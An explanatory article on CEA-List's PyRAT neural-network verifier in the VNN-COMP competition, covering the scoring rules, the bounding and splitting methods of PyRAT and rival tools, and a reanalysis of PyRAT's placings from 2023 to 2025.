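# CEA-List's PyRAT in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)

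## What does VNN-COMP ask a verifier to do, and how does it score the answers?

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) is an annual contest between *verifiers*, programs that try to prove or refute a stated property of a neural network over a whole set of inputs. A neural network is a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, which developers set by training on examples instead of writing the rules themselves. A network can be right on every example its developers try and still fail on an input that looks almost identical to one of them, so engineers who want to use a network in an aircraft or a power grid need to know how it behaves on whole ranges of inputs. VNN-COMP gives competing verifiers the same problems on computers of equal cost.

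CEA-List is a research institute within the CEA, France's atomic and alternative energy commission. Its verifier PyRAT, short for Python Reachability Assessment Tool, officially placed third in the competition in 2023, second in 2024, and third in 2025 and 2026.

### The verification problem

ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. According to Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, each network takes five numbers describing the aircraft's state, passes them through 300 neurons in six layers, and produces five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. The system issues the advice with the lowest output. The neurons apply ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

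*First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards this one. The property to prove is that neither "strong left" nor "strong right" ever has the lowest of the five outputs. Brix, Müller and colleagues describe the lowest output as the worst option, whereas the competition reports describe it as the advice issued, but the mathematical question is the same. A network, a property and a time limit make one *instance*, the basic task of the competition. The time limit for ACAS Xu in 2024 was 116 seconds.

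In general, let N be the network, X the set of inputs under consideration and Y the set of acceptable outputs. The property is:

for every x in X, N(x) lies in Y.

The same form covers image classifiers, where X might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small ε in each pixel, and Y might contain every output in which the correct label scores highest.

A verifier has *proved* the property when it reports that no input in X violates it. To have *refuted* the property, it must supply an input in X that violates it, called a *counterexample*. It may also run out of time or give up. The competition's files describe what a counterexample must satisfy rather than the property itself, so the reports often write "unsat" (unsatisfiable) for proved and "sat" (satisfiable) for refuted.

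Testing sample inputs can refute a property but cannot prove one. A grid with 100 values for each of the five ACAS Xu inputs has ten billion points, and a violation can still lie between them. Some violations are hard to find even for specialised tools. In 2024 the verifier Marabou, from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Stanford, refuted most of the false ACAS Xu properties in about one second each. On instance 83, which has a counterexample, Marabou took 83 seconds, PyRAT took 103, and four of the eight tools returned no answer.

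SobolBox, one of the entrants, relies on sampling alone. It spreads test points over the input set, searches near the most extreme outputs, and answers "unsat" if every output it has computed stays within bounds. Its developer describes those answers as "high-confidence but unsound" in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

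A *sound* verifier never reports a false property as proved. A *complete* verifier always reaches an answer, given enough time. PyRAT's developers described it in 2024 as sound, and as complete for networks built on ReLU. A complete verifier can still fail to reach an answer within 116 seconds. That year, neither PyRAT nor Marabou settled ACAS Xu instance 65, whose property is true. α,β-CROWN, which has won every edition since 2021, proved it in 22 seconds.

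### Formats, machines and time limits

According to its website, VNN-COMP grew out of a workshop in 2019. The first competition, in 2020, was a friendly comparison with no winner. Eight teams ran their tools on their own computers, which had from 4 to 40 processors and from 16 to 756 gigabytes of memory, so their running times weren't comparable.

From 2021 the organisers ran the tools themselves and required common file formats, ONNX for networks and VNN-LIB for properties. The first version of VNN-LIB could not express a condition relating a network's output to its input, so the proposers of one aircraft-taxiing benchmark added a connection that copied the inputs into the outputs. Version 2.0, new in 2026, removes several such limits and can express properties that involve more than one network.

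The machines come from Amazon's cloud service, and each team picks the type that suits its tool. From 2023 to 2026, teams could choose 64 virtual processors with no graphics processor, 32 with a recent graphics processor, or 8 with an older one. A graphics processor performs many simple calculations in parallel, which helps some verification methods but not others. In 2022 each of these machines cost about three dollars an hour. Matching machines by price is less strict than giving every tool the same hardware, but it lets tools without graphics code compete on reasonable terms.

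A *benchmark* is a set of related instances that the organisers score together. The ACAS Xu benchmark has 186: four properties on all 45 networks, and six more on one network each. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each instance, but the rules cap the total for a benchmark at six hours. This is why each ACAS Xu instance has a limit of 116 seconds, which adds up to 24 seconds less than six hours. The organisers have not always held to the cap, and in 2026 two benchmarks had totals of 15 and 11.5 hours.

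CEA-List paid for the computing in 2024, the year of PyRAT's best placing. Ties between organisers and entrants are common in this small field. Four people wrote the 2024 report: Stanley Bak, who supervised the tool nnenum; Taylor Johnson, who worked on NNV; Haoze Wu, who worked on Marabou; and Christopher Brix, who had helped to develop α,β-CROWN. The organisers publish the result files and scoring scripts, so outsiders can recompute the ranking.

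### Points, penalties and benchmark scores

The present point scheme dates from Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023), in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*:

| Answer on one instance | Points |
|---|---|
| Correctly proved | 10 |
| Correctly refuted, with a valid counterexample | 10 |
| No answer, time-out or crash | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −150 |

A wrong answer loses as many points as fifteen right answers earn. Guessing would gain points on average only if more than about 94% of the guesses were right, so a verifier that cannot decide should give no answer. In 2021 and 2022, the penalty had been 100 points. In 2023 the organisers also dropped a bonus for the fastest tools, and since then speed has not affected the score for answers given within the time limit. They still measure how long each tool takes to start up, but only to adjust the time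 limits.

The organisers then rescale each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100:

benchmark score = 100 × (the tool's points ÷ the best tool's points).

On ACAS Xu in 2024, for example, Marabou proved 134 properties and refuted 45, earning 1,790 points for 179 correct answers. One wrong answer lost it 150 points, leaving 1,640. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, solved all 186 instances and earned 1,860 points, so Marabou's score was 1,640 ÷ 1,860, or 88.2 out of 100. Without the error, it would have been 96.2.

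A negative total counts as 0. On the same benchmark, the verifier CORA finished with −3,990 points, after penalties that the organisers later traced to the format of its answers, and it scored 0. A tool that does badly on one benchmark can therefore miss out on up to 100 points in the final ranking, but it keeps the points it earned on other benchmarks.

Because each benchmark counts equally, an instance counts for more in a small benchmark than in a large one. In 2024, one correct answer added 4.8 points to a tool's score on cGAN, a set of 21 instances about image-generating networks, but less than 0.1 on safeNLP, a set of 1,080 instances about sentence classifiers. A tool can score 100 without solving every instance. On the image benchmark CIFAR100 in 2024, the best tool received 100 after answering 149 of 200 instances.

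A tool's final score is the sum of its scores on all benchmarks, and it gets zero for any it skips. The verifier NeVer2 entered four of the twelve main benchmarks in 2024, so it could not have scored above 400 out of 1,200. In their overview of the first three years, Brix and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the ranking towards tools that support every benchmark. They defend it as an incentive to build methods that also work on new problems, but grant that the work involved may deter new teams. For a user with one particular kind of network, a tool's score on the benchmark most similar to it is a better guide than its overall rank.

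### How the organisers decide that an answer is wrong

For most instances, nobody knows in advance whether the property is true. In 2021 the organisers settled disagreements between tools by majority vote. Since 2022, a tool that claims a violation has had to prove it with a counterexample. The organisers run the counterexample through the network using a standard program, ONNX Runtime, and check whether the output violates the property. If it does, any tool that reported the property as proved is penalised. Otherwise, the penalty goes to the tool that supplied the counterexample.

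Because computers round numbers, earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the property only within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could therefore both be correct, since one tool could prove the exact property while another refuted a slightly relaxed version of it. In 2026 a counterexample's input had to meet the stated conditions exactly. If its output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool kept its 10 points, but the organisers did not use the counterexample to penalise other tools.

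A larger gap remains in checking "proved" verdicts. If a property is false but no tool finds a counterexample, every tool that reports it as proved receives 10 points. The overview of the first three years describes the extreme case of a benchmark with no refutable instances, where a program that always answered "proved" could not be caught. The 2026 competition used SoundnessBench to address the problem. Its makers hid counterexamples where standard search methods have difficulty finding them. Requiring a checkable proof with each "proved" verdict would go further, but in 2026 the organisers still listed that as a long-term goal.

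### Who chooses the problems

Both competing teams and outsiders propose benchmarks. Collins Aerospace, for example, contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts. Among PyRAT's rivals, the α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed five of the benchmarks described in the 2024 report, and the Marabou and CORA teams one each. None of those descriptions names CEA-List as a proposer.

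In 2023 there were ten scored benchmarks and four unscored ones. Since 2024 the teams that enter tools have voted on the benchmarks. Those with votes from at least half of the participants form the *regular track*, and the others with at least one vote form the *extended track*. The organisers score both tracks, but the official ranking is based on the regular track. The regular track had 12 benchmarks in 2024 and 16 in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and it grew to 24 in 2026. Because entrants vote, a benchmark that few tools can handle is likely to end up in the extended track.

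*VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) set 8 May as the deadline for new benchmarks, 29 May for the vote and 30 June for the final versions of the tools. In between, teams may tune their tools to each benchmark. Many verifiers contain several methods and many settings, and choosing well among them can change the result considerably. To keep teams from fitting their settings to the exact questions, proposers supply a program that generates fresh instances from a random seed, and teams must fix their settings before the organisers release the final set. This is less effective for benchmarks whose questions never change, such as ACAS Xu, which consists of the same ten properties every year.

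Tuning lets each team show the best its tool can do, but an engineer with a new network, and without the developers' knowledge of the settings, may get weaker results than the tool achieved in the competition. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool runs across the benchmarks without any tuning, while PyRAT's say they select different modes and methods depending on the benchmark.

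## How does PyRAT reach a verdict, and how do α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NNV differ?

PyRAT's developers choose between modes that are variants of one procedure. PyRAT first searches for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes a region that is certain to contain every output the network can produce from the input set. If the whole region lies within the acceptable outputs, PyRAT has proved the property. Otherwise, it divides the problem into smaller ones and repeats the calculation on each. The other three verifiers also compute such regions and split the problem. They differ mainly in how they describe the region and how they treat ReLUs.

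*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) describes the tool, which CEA has been developing since 2019. To search for counterexamples, PyRAT runs random points and adversarial attacks through the original network. An adversarial attack changes an input step by step to bring the output closer to a violation. On 100 instances from the CIFAR100 benchmark, this search refuted 12 properties, and PyRAT needed a proof for the rest.

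### Intervals and zonotopes

Computing the exact set of outputs of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. PyRAT instead uses *abstract interpretation*, a technique from software verification. It computes with simple shapes that enclose all possible values rather than with single values.

A network with one input and one output is enough to compare the methods:

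y = ReLU(x) − x, for x between −1 and 1.

The property to prove is y ≥ −0.2. It is true because y equals −x when x is negative and 0 when x is positive, so y always lies between 0 and 1.

The simplest enclosing shape is an interval. ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1] and x in [−1, 1], so interval subtraction puts y in [−1, 2]. The lower end is below −0.2, so the proof fails. Interval arithmetic treats ReLU(x) and x as unrelated, so it allows y = −1, which would require ReLU(x) to be 0 when x is 1, an impossible combination. But intervals need only about two operations for each operation in the network. By default, PyRAT computes them alongside its other shapes and keeps the intersection.

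A *zonotope* is a centre plus weighted error terms, each of which ranges from −1 to 1. Several quantities can share an error term, which records the dependence between them. If x equals the error term e₁, a zonotope gives exactly 0 for x − x, whereas intervals give [−2, 2]. Zonotopes lose no precision under addition and multiplication by constants, which make up most of a network's arithmetic.

A ReLU needs a special rule. Suppose its input ranges over [l, u]. If the whole range is positive, the ReLU changes nothing, and if the whole range is negative, the result is 0. If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU is *unstable*, and PyRAT encloses it in a sloping band:

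ReLU(x) is replaced by a·x + b/2 + (b/2)·e, where a = u/(u − l), b = −ul/(u − l), and e is a new error term.

In the example, a and b are both ½, so

ReLU(x) is replaced by 0.5e₁ + 0.25 + 0.25e₂, and
y by −0.5e₁ + 0.25 + 0.25e₂.

The sizes of the weights add up to 0.75, so y lies within 0.75 of its centre, 0.25. Its range is therefore [−0.5, 1], which is half as wide as the interval result but still too wide for a proof.

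Every unstable ReLU adds an error term, and in large networks these terms can become numerous enough to slow the analysis. PyRAT can merge terms, which enlarges the shape but keeps the result sound. It also rewrites some networks before the analysis. If a property compares two outputs, PyRAT adds a layer that subtracts one from the other, so that shared error terms cancel. In an example from Lemesle and colleagues, the property is that the first output never exceeds the second. The outputs' separate ranges, [−7, 3] and [−3, 3], are not enough to decide this, but the first output minus the second lies in [−4, 0], which proves the property.

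### Constrained and hybrid zonotopes

A *constrained zonotope* is a zonotope whose error terms must also satisfy linear inequalities. For each unstable ReLU, PyRAT adds ReLU(x) ≥ 0 and ReLU(x) ≥ x. In the example, the second inequality is the same as y ≥ 0, so the property follows.

In a real network, PyRAT has to find the lowest output that many such constraints allow. General-purpose solvers slow down as the constraints multiply, and their rounding errors can make their answers unsound. PyRAT therefore gives each constraint a multiplier λ ≥ 0 and adjusts the multipliers by gradient ascent, taking small steps that raise the lower bound. Every choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, so stopping early makes the bound less precise but still sound. In the example, increasing the multiplier for ReLU(x) ≥ x from 0 to 0.6 raises the bound from −0.5 to −0.2, which is already enough, and increasing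 it to 1 raises the bound to 0.

*Hybrid zonotopes* also contain terms that can only be −1 or 1. These can represent the two cases of a ReLU exactly, but finding the bounds then requires a solver that handles both continuous and binary variables. Lemesle and colleagues tried this on a network with 75 hidden neurons that detects broken mooring lines on offshore platforms. Hybrid zonotopes proved all four of the network's properties in 6 seconds, compared with about 95 seconds for the fastest methods based on splitting, but they lost this advantage on larger networks.

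### Splitting on inputs or on ReLUs

*Branch and bound* means splitting an undecided problem into smaller cases and bounding each one. PyRAT can split the range of an input. If it splits the example at x = 0, the ReLU is stable in both halves. For x in [−1, 0], y = −x, so y lies in [0, 1]. For x in [0, 1], y = x − x, which a zonotope evaluates as 0. Together the halves give the exact range, [0, 1], and a proof. Intervals would still fail on the right half because they bound x − x by [−1, 1].

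When a network has several inputs, PyRAT chooses which one to split using a heuristic called ReCIPH. It multiplies the width of each input's range by a measure of how strongly the enclosed outputs depend on that input, and selects the input with the largest product. This works well for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs. But a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so halving the range of one colour value in one pixel achieves very little.

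For such networks, PyRAT can split on a ReLU instead. It analyses the network once with the ReLU's input forced to be negative and once with it forced to be positive. In each case the ReLU becomes a linear function, which PyRAT's shapes represent exactly. A ReLU usually depends on many inputs, so one split restricts many of them together. After enough splits no unstable ReLU remains, which is why the developers claim that PyRAT is complete for ReLU networks. Each split can double the number of cases, so the choice of ReLU matters a great deal. PyRAT estimates each ReLU's influence on the output from the weight of its error term. This estimate ignores how fixing one ReLU affects later ones, and Lemesle and colleagues plan to improve it.

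They compared the methods on a laptop, using a single processor thread, with the laptop's graphics processor for CIFAR100. The table gives the number of properties that each method proved or refuted:

| Method | ACAS Xu (186 instances) | CIFAR100, medium network (100 instances) |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes, no splitting | 17 | 12 |
| Constrained zonotopes, no splitting | 55 | 20 |
| Zonotopes, splitting on inputs | 178 | not reported |
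| Constrained zonotopes, splitting on inputs | 185 | 20 |
| Constrained zonotopes, splitting on ReLUs | 125 | 44 |
| Hybrid zonotopes | 36 | 0 (all timed out) |

Splitting on inputs was clearly better for ACAS Xu. On the image network, it did not increase the total, while splitting on ReLUs more than doubled it. More precise shapes do not always save time. On the mooring network, constrained zonotopes needed fewer input splits than ordinary ones, but one analysis took about 0.03 seconds instead of 0.006, and they took longer overall, 140 seconds compared with 95.

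### Rounding errors

The formulas above assume exact arithmetic. With rounding, a computed lower bound could be slightly too high, and a verifier might then accept a false property. PyRAT can guard against this by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up at every operation, so that the true value always lies between them. This mode works only on CPUs, because PyRAT cannot control the direction of rounding on a GPU. Users can also switch it off to save time, so running PyRAT on a CPU does not guarantee this protection.

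### How α,β-CROWN adjusts its bounds

The main method of α,β-CROWN is *bound propagation*: carrying linear lower and upper bounds through a network's layers to bound its output. For an unstable ReLU, any line αx with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. The standard zonotope rule gives the lower edge of its band the same slope as the upper edge, whereas α,β-CROWN can adjust the lower slope separately. In the example,

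y ≥ αx − x = −(1 − α)x,

and the lowest value on the right-hand side is −(1 − α). A slope of ½ gives −0.5, the same as the zonotope. A slope of 1 amounts to choosing ReLU(x) ≥ x, and it proves y ≥ 0 without any split. The α step consists of adjusting all such slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound.

The β step uses splits on ReLUs. Suppose α,β-CROWN is checking the case x ≤ 0, where y = −x. Simple bound propagation would still include every x between −1 and 1 and return a lower bound of −1 on y. A multiplier β ≥ 0 adds the condition x ≤ 0. Because βx cannot be positive in this case, y ≥ −x + βx, and β = 1 gives y ≥ 0. PyRAT's multipliers for constrained zonotopes work the same way.

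*Cutting planes* are further linear inequalities that remove parts of the enclosure where no violation can lie. In the 2024 competition report by Brix and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team describes a new method, BICCOS, that derives cuts from cases the verifier has already settled. If the verifier has shown that a combination of ReLU states contains no violation, it can exclude that combination from the remaining cases. The 2025 entry added Clip-and-Verify, which discards parts of a case already shown to be free of violations. According to the team's description in the report by Kaulen and colleagues, this reduced problem size and running time by more than half on one set of networks for stability proofs. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass the problem to a solver for yes-or-no variables.

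Most of this work is large matrix calculations, which suit graphics processors, and α,β-CROWN can process many cases of a split problem at once. PyRAT can also use a graphics processor, but then it loses its protection against rounding errors.

### How Marabou and NNV handle the two cases

Marabou turns the question into a search for a violation. In the example, with r standing for ReLU(x), it would look for numbers that satisfy

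−1 ≤ x ≤ 1, y = r − x, y < −0.2, and either (x ≤ 0 and r = 0) or (x ≥ 0 and r = x).

In the first case, y equals −x, which is at least 0, and in the second, y is 0. Neither case allows y < −0.2, so the constraints have no solution and the property holds. A solution would have been a counterexample.

Trying every combination of cases is impossible for a network with hundreds of unstable ReLUs. Marabou uses a specialised optimisation procedure together with abstract interpretation, which narrows the ranges and can settle some ReLUs without a split. Its Split-and-Conquer algorithm distributes the remaining work over many processors. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) compares dividing this work by splitting on inputs and by splitting on ReLUs, and notes that splitting on inputs scales poorly to networks with hundreds or thousands of inputs. PyRAT's results on CIFAR100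 are consistent with this.

NNV, from Vanderbilt University, encloses values in *star sets*. A star set is a centre plus weighted directions, with linear constraints on the weights, so it is closely related to a constrained zonotope. In its exact mode, NNV cuts the star at x = 0. One resulting star contains the outputs y = −x and the other y = 0, which together give the exact range [0, 1]. Each unstable ReLU can double the number of stars, so NNV uses this mode only when the computation is feasible. It normally tests a fixed number of sample inputs, then tries a coarse enclosure, then a tighter one, and finally the exact analysis. When a property is false, the exact analysis can return the full set of counterexamples.

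Since 2025, NNV has also included conformal prediction, a statistical method for networks too large for star sets. It gives probabilistic guarantees, which are weaker than a proof.

The example shows the standard methods and not each tool's full code, which has other ways of settling such a small problem.

### Machines, licences and supported networks

The competition reports list the following set-ups. Gurobi is a commercial optimisation program, and MATLAB is commercial mathematics software.

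| | PyRAT | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics processor in 2023 and 2024 | no | yes | no | no |
| Graphics processor in 2025 | no | yes | did not enter | yes, for the statistical method only |
| Graphics processor in 2026 | yes | yes | did not enter | yes, for the statistical method only |
| Source code | closed | public | public | public |
| Other software | none listed | Gurobi for some benchmarks | Gurobi optional | MATLAB |
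| Complete for ReLU networks | yes, with splitting | yes, with splitting | yes | yes, in exact mode |

PyRAT is still closed source. Lemesle and colleagues state that CEA can provide it free under an academic licence for research and teaching, and PyRAT's 2026 competition entry mentions the same licence. Licensed researchers can run PyRAT on their own networks, but outsiders cannot inspect its code for mistakes as they can with α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NNV.

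All four handle more than simple ReLU networks. α,β-CROWN supports the broadest range of standard architectures, including transformers, the design behind large language models. Since 2023 it has also been able to split on functions other than ReLU, such as sines and sigmoids (smooth S-shaped curves). Marabou supports graph neural networks, which work on data about connected objects. NNV also covers networks that control a physical system, where each output affects the next input. PyRAT supports convolutional networks, the usual type for images, as well as sigmoid and softmax functions.

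### What changed in PyRAT after 2023

In the 2023 report by Brix and colleagues, PyRAT's team listed intervals, zonotopes and polyhedra as its shapes, and described splitting only on inputs. For larger networks, PyRAT used graphics processors and local searches for counterexamples. The team called the tool sound but did not claim it was complete, and entered it in eight benchmarks. In the 2024 description, the team added constrained zonotopes and splitting on ReLUs, and claimed completeness for ReLU networks. It entered every benchmark that year. In the laptop tests, PyRAT proved none of the 100 CIFAR100 properties with ordinary zonotopes and 32 with constrained zonotopes and splitting on ReLUs, which suggests that the additions matter a lot for images.

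The 2024 description also mentions fast GPU computation for larger ReLU networks. But PyRAT competed on a machine without a GPU until 2026, so it placed second in 2024 without that speed-up.

In 2025 the team added transformers to its list of supported networks, but two months after that year's competition, Lemesle and colleagues wrote that work on transformers and recurrent networks had only started. Ladner and colleagues report that by 2026 PyRAT could handle the multi-network properties of VNN-LIB 2.0. Zonotopes suit these properties because the outputs of two networks can share error terms, as x and ReLU(x) do in the example.

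## Where did PyRAT place, and do the placings survive correction?

PyRAT's third place in 2025 is its firmest official placing, because it is the same under both scoring rules that the organisers tried. Its third place in 2023 depends on how one treats a rival's false proofs, and its second place in 2024 depends on how one treats another rival's badly formatted answers.

The table gives the overall scores of PyRAT and five rivals. Each benchmark is worth at most 100 points, so the maximum total depends on the number of benchmarks. A dash means the verifier has no score in that ranking.

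| | 2023 | 2024 regular track, official | 2024 regular track, corrected | 2024 extended track, official | 2025 regular track |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 930.9 | 1200.0 | 1200.0 | 900.0 | 1566.9 |
| NeuralSAT | 547.0 | 0 | 1113.1 | 46.4 | 1430.2 |
| PyRAT | 585.5 | 1000.8 | 1000.8 | 398.5 | 1228.4 |
| Marabou | 594.1 | 751.0 | 751.0 | – | – |
| nnenum | 441.9 | 572.5 | 572.5 | 72.2 | 740.3 |
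| NNV | 176.4 | 530.0 | 530.0 | – | 796.4 |
| Highest possible | 1000 | 1200 | 1200 | 900 | 1600 |
| PyRAT's place | 3rd | 2nd | 3rd | 2nd | 3rd |

First place is not in doubt, since α,β-CROWN leads every ranking from 2023 to 2025, official or alternative.

### 2023: third, second or fifth

Marabou finished only 8.6 points ahead of PyRAT in 2023. PyRAT left two of the 21 instances in the cGAN benchmark unsolved. Solving both would have added 9.5 points and put it in second place.

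Marabou's total also included 100 points it should not have received. They came from a benchmark on vision transformers, a type of image-recognition network. In each of its 200 instances, the verifier must determine whether a small network keeps the correct label for every image that differs from a given one by at most 1/255 in each colour value. Marabou reported proving this in all 200. α,β-CROWN, the only other verifier with a score on this benchmark, proved it in 79.

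The α,β-CROWN team then discovered that Marabou's method was unsound on these networks. Brix and colleagues explain in the 2023 report that Marabou first bounded the network's values and then passed the remaining problem to the optimiser Gurobi. Gurobi could return "infeasible", meaning that no violation exists, on problems where a counterexample would be expected. The competition's check missed the error because it relies on some verifier finding a counterexample. That was unlikely here because the benchmark's proposers had already removed the images for which they could find one.

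The organisers added a note to the results but left the scores unchanged. Subtracting the 100 points leaves Marabou with 494.1, so PyRAT moves up to second and Marabou drops to fourth, behind NeuralSAT. This ranking is recalculated from the published scores and is not official.

Removing all 100 points is reasonable, even though at least 79 of the 200 properties were true, because a method that can report a proof where a counterexample exists has not proved any of them. The normal penalties would have had much the same effect. If other verifiers had shown only eight of Marabou's 200 answers to be wrong, Marabou would have fallen just behind PyRAT.

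One further correction could return PyRAT to third place. NeuralSAT scored nothing on a traffic-sign benchmark because the organisers counted 35 of its answers as wrong. Brix and colleagues attribute the 35 penalties to constraints that NeuralSAT parsed incorrectly, although their note names a different benchmark. NeuralSAT would have about 630 points and overtake PyRAT if all 35 answers counted as correct, but would stay at 547.0 if they were ignored. The case for counting them as correct is weak because misreading a property is a fault in the verifier, and a user would get the wrong answer too.

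Another scoring rule would have hurt PyRAT badly. Verifiers were supposed to record both the input of a counterexample and the network's output for that input. Several tools left out the output or gave one that did not match the organisers' calculation. The rules did not make clear what should happen in such cases, so the organisers ignored the recorded outputs and computed them afresh from the inputs. They also published the ranking that would have resulted from penalising these faults:

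| | Official score, 2023 | Score under the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 930.9 | 830.9 |
| Marabou | 594.1 | 531.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 547.0 | 469.6 |
| nnenum | 441.9 | 441.9 |
| PyRAT | 585.5 | 276.6 |

PyRAT would have lost more than half its points and finished fifth. It would still have finished fifth if Marabou had lost its 100 points for the vision transformers, because Marabou would have had 431.6 left.

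The official rule is the better test of whether a verifier has refuted a property. If an input violates the property when the organisers run it through the network, the property is false, whatever output the verifier recorded. The stricter rule is still of practical interest because, while a missing output is a clerical fault, an incorrect one may mean that the verifier computes the network differently from the standard software.

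### 2024: how much did the format fault matter?

In 2024 PyRAT finished second, almost 250 points ahead of Marabou. Marabou had 403 penalised answers that year, nearly all of them on the sentence-classification benchmark safeNLP. Even if all 403 had been correct, Marabou would have reached only about 859 points, well short of PyRAT's 1000.8.

NeuralSAT is the more serious challenger. It officially finished last with 0 points, although it correctly proved 489 properties. It also reported 281 violations, and the organisers deducted 150 points for each because the answers did not follow the expected output format. These penalties exceeded the points it earned. On the Metaroom benchmark, which tests image recognition under small camera movements, NeuralSAT proved 91 of 100 properties and reported 7 violations. It earned 910 points, lost 1,050, and so scored 0.

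In the 2024 report, Brix and colleagues call the difference in format minor and say that NeuralSAT identified both true and false properties correctly. The verifier CORA had the same problem. The teams did not notice it when they submitted their tools, because the verdicts looked right and the organisers ran the scoring program only later. In the corrected scores, given in an appendix, NeuralSAT takes second place with 1113.1 points and PyRAT drops to third.

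The format fault alone cannot account for this change. The official results contain NeuralSAT scores for only eight of the twelve regular benchmarks, and eight benchmarks are worth at most 800 points. Recalculating from the published results gives the following totals for NeuralSAT:

| Treatment of NeuralSAT's 281 reported violations | NeuralSAT's score | PyRAT's place |
|---|---|---|
| Penalised, as in the official ranking | 0 | 2nd |
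| Ignored | about 429 | 2nd |
| Counted as correct | about 725 | 2nd |
| Organisers' corrected ranking | 1113.1 | 3rd |

A score of 1113.1 is possible only if NeuralSAT also earned points on the other four benchmarks. The appendix is titled "Results After Tool Updates", which suggests that at least some of the scores come from later runs, but its explanation mentions only the format. The correction is easy to reproduce in the extended track, by contrast, where counting NeuralSAT's 11 penalised answers as correct raises its score from 46.4 to 70.9, which matches the appendix apart from rounding.

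There are good reasons for the official ranking to stand. The rules described the required format, and every team had to meet it. If the corrected scores include later runs, using them would also have given two teams a second chance that the others did not have. The organisers instead planned changes for future years: they would describe the format in more detail, run the scoring program when teams submit their tools, and give unreadable answers 0 points rather than a penalty.

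For someone choosing a verifier, the corrected ranking is still more informative. A score of 0 doesn't measure how well NeuralSAT analyses networks, and a user can easily fix a badly formatted answer file. The 2025 results also support the corrected order. NeuralSAT had only five penalties in that year's official ranking and again finished between α,β-CROWN and PyRAT. This isn't conclusive evidence about 2024, because both tools had changed since then.

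PyRAT does better if both tracks count. It remains second in the extended track after the correction, with 398.5 points against 900 for α,β-CROWN, 72.2 for nnenum and 70.9 for NeuralSAT. Across both tracks, PyRAT has 1399.3 points and NeuralSAT 1184.0, even with NeuralSAT's corrected scores. Although NeuralSAT was stronger on the problems that most teams had voted for, PyRAT finished ahead of NeuralSAT because it could handle more of the others. Only four of the eight verifiers scored in the extended track, and PyRAT earned points on eight of the track's nine scored benchmarks.

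The organisers were lenient about incomplete counterexample files in 2023 and strict about the answer format in 2024, and both decisions helped PyRAT's official placing. If they had been lenient in both years and had also removed Marabou's unsound proofs, PyRAT would have placed second in 2023 and third in 2024. If they had been strict in both years, it would have placed fifth in 2023 and second in 2024.

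### 2025: third under both rules

In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues published two rankings, one of which allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples. PyRAT was third in both, with 1228.4 points in the official ranking and 1218.5 in the other. It finished 201.8 and 141.6 points behind NeuralSAT, and more than 240 points ahead of fourth-placed CORA in each. NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place between the two rankings.

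PyRAT appears in the results for 15 of the 16 regular benchmarks. Full marks on the missing one would not have lifted it to second place under either rule. Marabou was not in the 2025 ranking, so there is no new comparison between it and PyRAT for that year.

### CEA-List's account of the results

CEA-List's *PyRAT's successful performance in a formal verification competition* reports third place in 2023 and second in 2024, which are the correct official placings. The article does not mention the corrected 2024 ranking, but it is undated and may be older than the competition report, published in December 2024. It also does not mention Marabou's unsound proofs, although mentioning them would have been to PyRAT's advantage.

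CEA-List presents the results as the research community's recognition of PyRAT as a "top-tier tool". The scores support this insofar as PyRAT has regularly finished in the top three of seven or eight entrants. CEA-List also treats second place as confirmation that PyRAT can keep AI systems safe and secure. A ranking cannot show this, because it only compares verifiers with one another on a chosen set of problems, and a verifier can come second while leaving many of them unsolved.

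According to the same article, PyRAT became much faster and more accurate within a year. All eight benchmarks that PyRAT entered in 2023 returned in 2024, and its combined score on them barely changed, from 585.5 to about 584. It gained about 47 points on the six that were in the 2024 regular track and lost about 48 on the two in the extended track. Its overall score did rise from 63% of the winner's total in 2023 to 83% in 2024, but the two years' totals cover different benchmarks.

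This comparison is rough because most of the instances were new and each score depends on that year's best tool. It also leaves out the image benchmarks that PyRAT first entered in 2024, where its new methods mattered most. Still, it suggests that PyRAT rose in the ranking largely because it entered more benchmarks, the competition split into two tracks, and NeuralSAT scored 0.

### Funding and competing interests

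CEA-List helped pay for the computing in two of these years. It was the only sponsor the organisers thank for computing costs in 2024, and it shared those costs with MathWorks in 2025. MathWorks also has an interest in the field, since it sells MATLAB, which both NNV and CORA require.

Most of the direct ties between organisers and entrants involve PyRAT's rivals. Christopher Brix co-wrote the 2023 report and was on that year's α,β-CROWN team. Six of the 2025 report's eleven authors belonged to the teams behind CORA, NeuralSAT, NNV and nnenum. The organising committee that VNN-COMP announced for 2026 included members of the same four teams. Nobody from CEA-List co-wrote the 2023, 2024 or 2025 report. Julien Girard-Satabin of CEA-List co-wrote the 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues, but the competition descriptions from 2023 to 2025 do not list him on PyRAT's team.

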